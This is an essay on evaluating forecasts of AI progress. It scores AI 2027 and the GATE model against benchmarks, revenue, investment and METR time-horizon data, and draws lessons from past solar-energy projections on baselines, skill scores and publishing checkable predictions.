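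A forecaster with measurements of AI time horizons from 2019 to 2026 could fit the model to those up to 2024, predict the rest and measure the errors. METR, and Nguyen and Fithian, ran a similar test by holding back some tasks and predicting the results. Holding back years is an imperfect test because the forecaster already knows what happened in 2025 and may have chosen the equations with that in mind. The forecaster could also start the model today and run it backwards to see whether it gives a believable past, or publish predictions for next year and wait, which is the slowest test and the hardest to cheat.

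All of these tests need a rival forecast, because an error is only large or small compared with what someone could have done without the model. The usual rival is a naive baseline, such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues". A skill score compares the two:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{baseline's error}}$$

A positive score means the model beat the baseline. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it makes sense to count errors in doublings. If an AI's time horizon turns out to be 40 hours, forecasts of 10 and 160 hours are both off by two doublings.

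### Running AI 2027 backwards

titotal's backwards run of the AI 2027 simulation, which exposed the bug in its speed-up formula, put research in 2022 at about 0.6 times its 2024 speed. The formula starts at 1.1 in 2025, so research would have become 83% faster in about three years, far more than Jurkovic's estimate of 3% to 30%. (titotal's own figure, 66%, is the rise from 0.6 to 1.0.)

The program already used Jurkovic's estimate as its starting value of 1.1. titotal suspected that the forecasters thought this was enough to make the model agree with the estimate. But a speed-up is only meaningful relative to some earlier year, and the formula didn't keep the value for 2022 close to 1.

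The formula Lifland intended implies a gain of 7% to 9% by 2025, which is within Jurkovic's range. This is only weak support, because any formula that levels off near 1 in the past would pass the same test.

The 3% to 30% range was also a judgement, so the backwards run compared the model's output with the forecasters' own estimate and couldn't show whether either was right. In a later randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The forecasters have since lowered their estimate for that period.

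### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters compared their scenario with events. They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress was on schedule and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall they put the pace at about 0.65. These are some of the results:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
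| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (500 real programming problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Pace of the 80% time horizon, against a run of the model | 1 | 1.04 |
| Pace of the 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 1 | 0.66 |

The last two rows use the same measurements. The graph contained the coding error found months after the critique, so the forecasters also compared the measurements with runs of the real model. They chose a central run from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, sooner than their median forecast. A pace of 1.04 therefore means that the time horizon grew about as fast as in one of the model's faster runs.

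The overall pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central. This gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is reasonable, but a forecaster should choose the method before seeing the results.

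A survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI, gives something to compare this with. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* sets their median forecasts beside the outcomes:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
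| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

People who forecast without a simulation predicted benchmark results fairly well and revenue badly. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion.

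The survey also included Epoch AI's estimate that the highest possible scores on the seven RE-Bench tasks average 1.82. The AI 2027 forecasters Lifland and Jurkovic could have used this estimate, but they had assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, which is above that average.

### The 2026 predictions

In AI 2027, AI at the end of 2026 has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) and makes software research 1.9 times as fast. The year isn't quite over, but there is enough evidence to grade these figures provisionally.

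In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public AI systems reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The 80% horizon is always shorter, so public systems are at least 2.2 doublings short of AI 2027's value, or about eight months behind at the current rate. AI companies' unreleased systems may be closer.

The naive trend's accuracy depended on which years it was fitted to. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reported a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Extended by twenty months, that trend gives 6 hours. The same data gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025 alone, which leads to 44 hours. The measured horizon was 27 hours, so the long trend was 2.2 doublings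 too low and the short one 0.7 too high. Someone who picked the baseline after seeing the result could make almost any model look good or bad.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. That measurement had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so it gave her little reason to abandon the forecast. November's 27 hours is well inside her range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

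AI 2027's forecast of research speed now looks too slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI, and the same conversion turns METR's range into roughly 1.2 to 2.4. The speed-up of 1.9 in AI 2027 covers only software research, and the forecast's code averages it with an unchanged rate for computing power to get 1.45 overall. Lifland and colleagues calculate that actual progress is five months ahead of the scenario.

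This evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

Data from other companies suggest, by contrast, that the forecasts are too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about the use of AI in their own research. An extrapolation based on METR's benchmark gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He found the AI 2027 scenario's forecast more than 110 times too high for both companies.

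Naam addresses several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Still, a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is plausible. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. So the same scenario is eight months behind on METR's tasks, five months ahead on Anthropic's research speed and far too optimistic about daily work at OpenAI. The forecasters had named METR's horizon as their measure, so eight months is the fairest assessment of that prediction.

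### Scoring GATE when its conditions fail

GATE is harder to test because its outputs are conditional. It calculates how much the world should invest if a single planner knows that AI will eventually do every task, and how fast the economy would then grow. If actual investment or growth differs, either the equations are wrong or the conditions didn't hold.

GATE's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, more than 60 times the $381 billion of capital spending that Wachter and Wachter count that year for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Without Oracle their total is $360 billion, whereas Tom's Hardware (2026) gives about $410 billion for the same four companies. Their total is probably lower because they use Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June, and Microsoft's spending was rising fast.

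These figures and GATE's don't cover the same things. The companies' totals include some warehouses and offices but leave out most research staff, chip factories, smaller cloud companies (about $38 billion) and all of China, all of which belong in GATE's total. Even if the true figure were $1.5 trillion, about four times the companies' total, GATE's would still be 17 times higher.

Potlogea and Ho could not determine which of their explanations accounts for the gap. With spillovers and investor doubt added to GATE, the planner still spent roughly 40 times as much as the five companies. The other explanations, such as expected regulation, are not quantified, so together they could account for a gap of any size. A comparison with observed investment therefore can't provide evidence against the model.

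The way around this is to replace the condition with what really happened. Suppose we remove GATE's planner and spend all of the five companies' $381 billion on chips. By GATE's cost formula, that buys chips worth only $16 billion at list price, because the rest goes to the cost of expanding quickly. If the companies spent just a third of their money on chips, they bought about $127 billion worth. Making the starting stock ten times larger raises the formula's result to $68 billion, which is still too low. Some of the cost of rapid expansion may fall on chip makers and not appear in their customers' accounts. Even so, the formula, which is behind most of the $25 trillion, seems to make costs rise much too steeply with the speed of expansion for 2025.

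GATE's default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast a little over 3%. If growth turns out to be 3%, GATE's defenders could say that nobody spent the $25 trillion included in that run, so the model never predicted 23% for the world as it is.

With actual spending, GATE's chip stock grows 2.3-fold during 2025, or about 3.9-fold after accounting for better software. Using between half and all of that stock for training in 2026 raises the automated share of tasks from 10% to between 14% and 18%. The hand formula for output then gives growth of 7% to 18%. For the planner's spending, the same method gave 21% to 35% while GATE itself gave 23%, so the lower end is probably the better guide. Growth of 3% in 2027 would therefore be evidence against GATE's automation settings as well as its planner.

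If companies use less than about 28% of their computing power for training, they don't reach GATE's automation threshold in 2026, and GATE predicts ordinary growth. Anyone who wants to score GATE in 2028 should write down now which data they will use to measure that share.

### Forecasts of solar power

Energy modellers have a much longer record of projections to learn from than AI forecasters do. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly solar installations staying roughly flat, while real installations kept rising. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues, 2017) found that models had consistently underestimated solar power. It attributed the missed growth to rapid learning by manufacturers and to policies that specifically supported solar power.

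In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 model projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would have fallen to 77% of their original level at the average projected rate and 54% at the most optimistic rate, but they fell to about 20%.

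A wide spread of projections can seem to cover the uncertainty and still exclude the actual outcome. Here the outcome fell outside the range of all 2,905 projections, because many of the models shared conveniences such as a minimum cost for solar panels and a limit on how fast installations could grow. Varying the models' other parameters would not have revealed the problem, but comparing each year's projection with the next year's installations would have. The errors were nearly always in the same direction, which would be unlikely if they were random.

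Way and colleagues relied instead on simple trends that researchers had tested on more than 50 technologies. The test pretends that it is some earlier year, fits the trend to the data available then, forecasts the following years and records the errors. Repeating this for many technologies and starting years shows how wrong such forecasts usually are. For a trend fitted to $m$ years of data, with independent yearly shocks of standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error $\tau$ years ahead is

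$$\sigma\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend. If there are seven years of data on AI time horizons and the typical yearly shock is half a doubling, the typical error is about half a doubling one year ahead and 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8, five years ahead. The formula gives a minimum because it leaves out the chance that the trend itself changes.

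Their cost forecasts are also conditional, and anyone can score them. The main method, Wright's law, predicts a technology's cost from the total amount the world has ever produced. If each doubling of that total cuts the cost by 20%, an eightfold increase cuts it to 51% of its starting level. A critic who doubts the production forecasts can put in the real figures later and test the cost equation alone. Forecasters using this method can learn from dozens of technologies, an advantage AI forecasters lack because there is only one AI industry.

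Trutnevyte's study of Britain's power stations was a test of this type too, with actual fuel prices and demand in place of forecasts.

### What a hit is worth

A correct prediction supports a model only if its rivals would have got it wrong. Take the two curves compared earlier for AI 2027, one that reaches infinity after 45 months and one that never does. After 24 months they give time horizons of 38 and 21 hours. Suppose METR then measures 30 hours, with a typical error of one doubling. The measurement is 0.33 doublings from the first curve and 0.49 from the second, so it changes the odds between them by a factor of

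$$e^{(0.49^2 - 0.33^2)/2} \approx 1.07$$

Two people who started at even odds would now be at 52 to 48. After 36 months the curves give about 9,900 and 400 hours, and a measurement near either value would be enough to decide between them. That measurement would come too late to be much use as a warning, even if METR could measure horizons that long.

The 2025 survey has the same limitation. Respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later, so the scores gave little evidence about which group was right.

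A forecast can also turn out right because many were made. Five of titotal's six simple curves gave dates spread from 2026 to 2035, so one of them was likely to be close whatever happened. A flawed model can predict well if its errors cancel out. The AI Futures Model fixed the original AI 2027 program's known bugs and its neglect of diminishing returns to research. But in August 2026, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, the AI Futures Model predicted worse than the original program, despite being better built.

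This shows that repairing the known faults in a model won't necessarily bring it closer to the truth, because the remaining faults may all bias it in the same direction. It doesn't vindicate the old program, which reached its dates through mistakes that its authors have admitted.

### Publishing predictions that others can score

Modellers should publish a dated table of checkable outputs along with the model. Each row needs a quantity, a date, the data that will settle it, the model's value and a baseline. Here is how such a table might have looked for GATE and AI 2027, with the outcomes filled in later:

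| Output | Data that settle it | Model | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 (GATE) | Five companies' accounts | $25 trillion | $341 billion, if spending grew as fast as in 2024 | $381 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | Published scores | 85% | 72%, no change | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | Reported revenue | $18 billion | $16.5 billion, a tripling | About $20 billion |
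| World growth in 2027 (GATE) | International Monetary Fund, 2028 | 23% | About 3% | Not yet known |

AI 2027 beat the baseline on revenue, with a skill score of 0.43. On SWE-bench Verified it scored −3.2, because its error was about four times as large as that of a forecast of no progress. Forecasts given as ranges are better than single values because they can also be checked for overconfidence. Outcomes should fall outside an 80% range about one time in five, and a much higher rate suggests the forecaster was overconfident.

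A count of hits is much less informative without a baseline. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That openness is rare, but a 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how surprising the predictions were.

The table should include outputs for which the model and its rivals make different near-term predictions, and favour quantities that can be measured reliably. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of AI time horizons was far more stable than the horizons themselves, so it is the better number to score. For a conditional forecast, the modeller should list the conditions as measurable inputs and publish code that can be rerun with the real values once they are known.

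Finally, the modeller needs a rule for revising the model, written before the results come in. Similarly, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives a verdict on each major prediction in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and states what evidence would reverse that verdict. For GATE, a rule might be to raise the model's estimate of the computing power needed for automation if growth in 2027 is below 7% even though companies spent what they had forecast and used at least half of their chips for training.

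The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often, but not by a fixed rule. They moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, by Lifland and colleagues, changed the forecasts only slightly, and the November update brought the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027.

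One of the November methods keeps the AI Futures Model and selects the runs that match METR's estimate of 1.7. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among those runs is February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well makes the date later. This is a sensible way to update, but it relies on a small and extreme fraction of the runs, where the equations are least tested. It also treats 1.7 as better known than it is. A gentler rule would give each run a weight

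$$w = e^{-(\ln x - \ln 1.7)^2/(2s^2)}$$

where $x$ is the run's speed-up in November 2026 and $s$ is the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR's wide range suggests an $s$ of about 0.3, and a run with a speed-up of 1.3 would then keep two-thirds of its full weight. The forecast would still move earlier, but by less.

Whichever rule a forecaster uses, METR's estimate has now gone into the model, so it can't also serve as a test. The next test has to come from data that nobody has seen yet, such as METR's next assessment of the same company.
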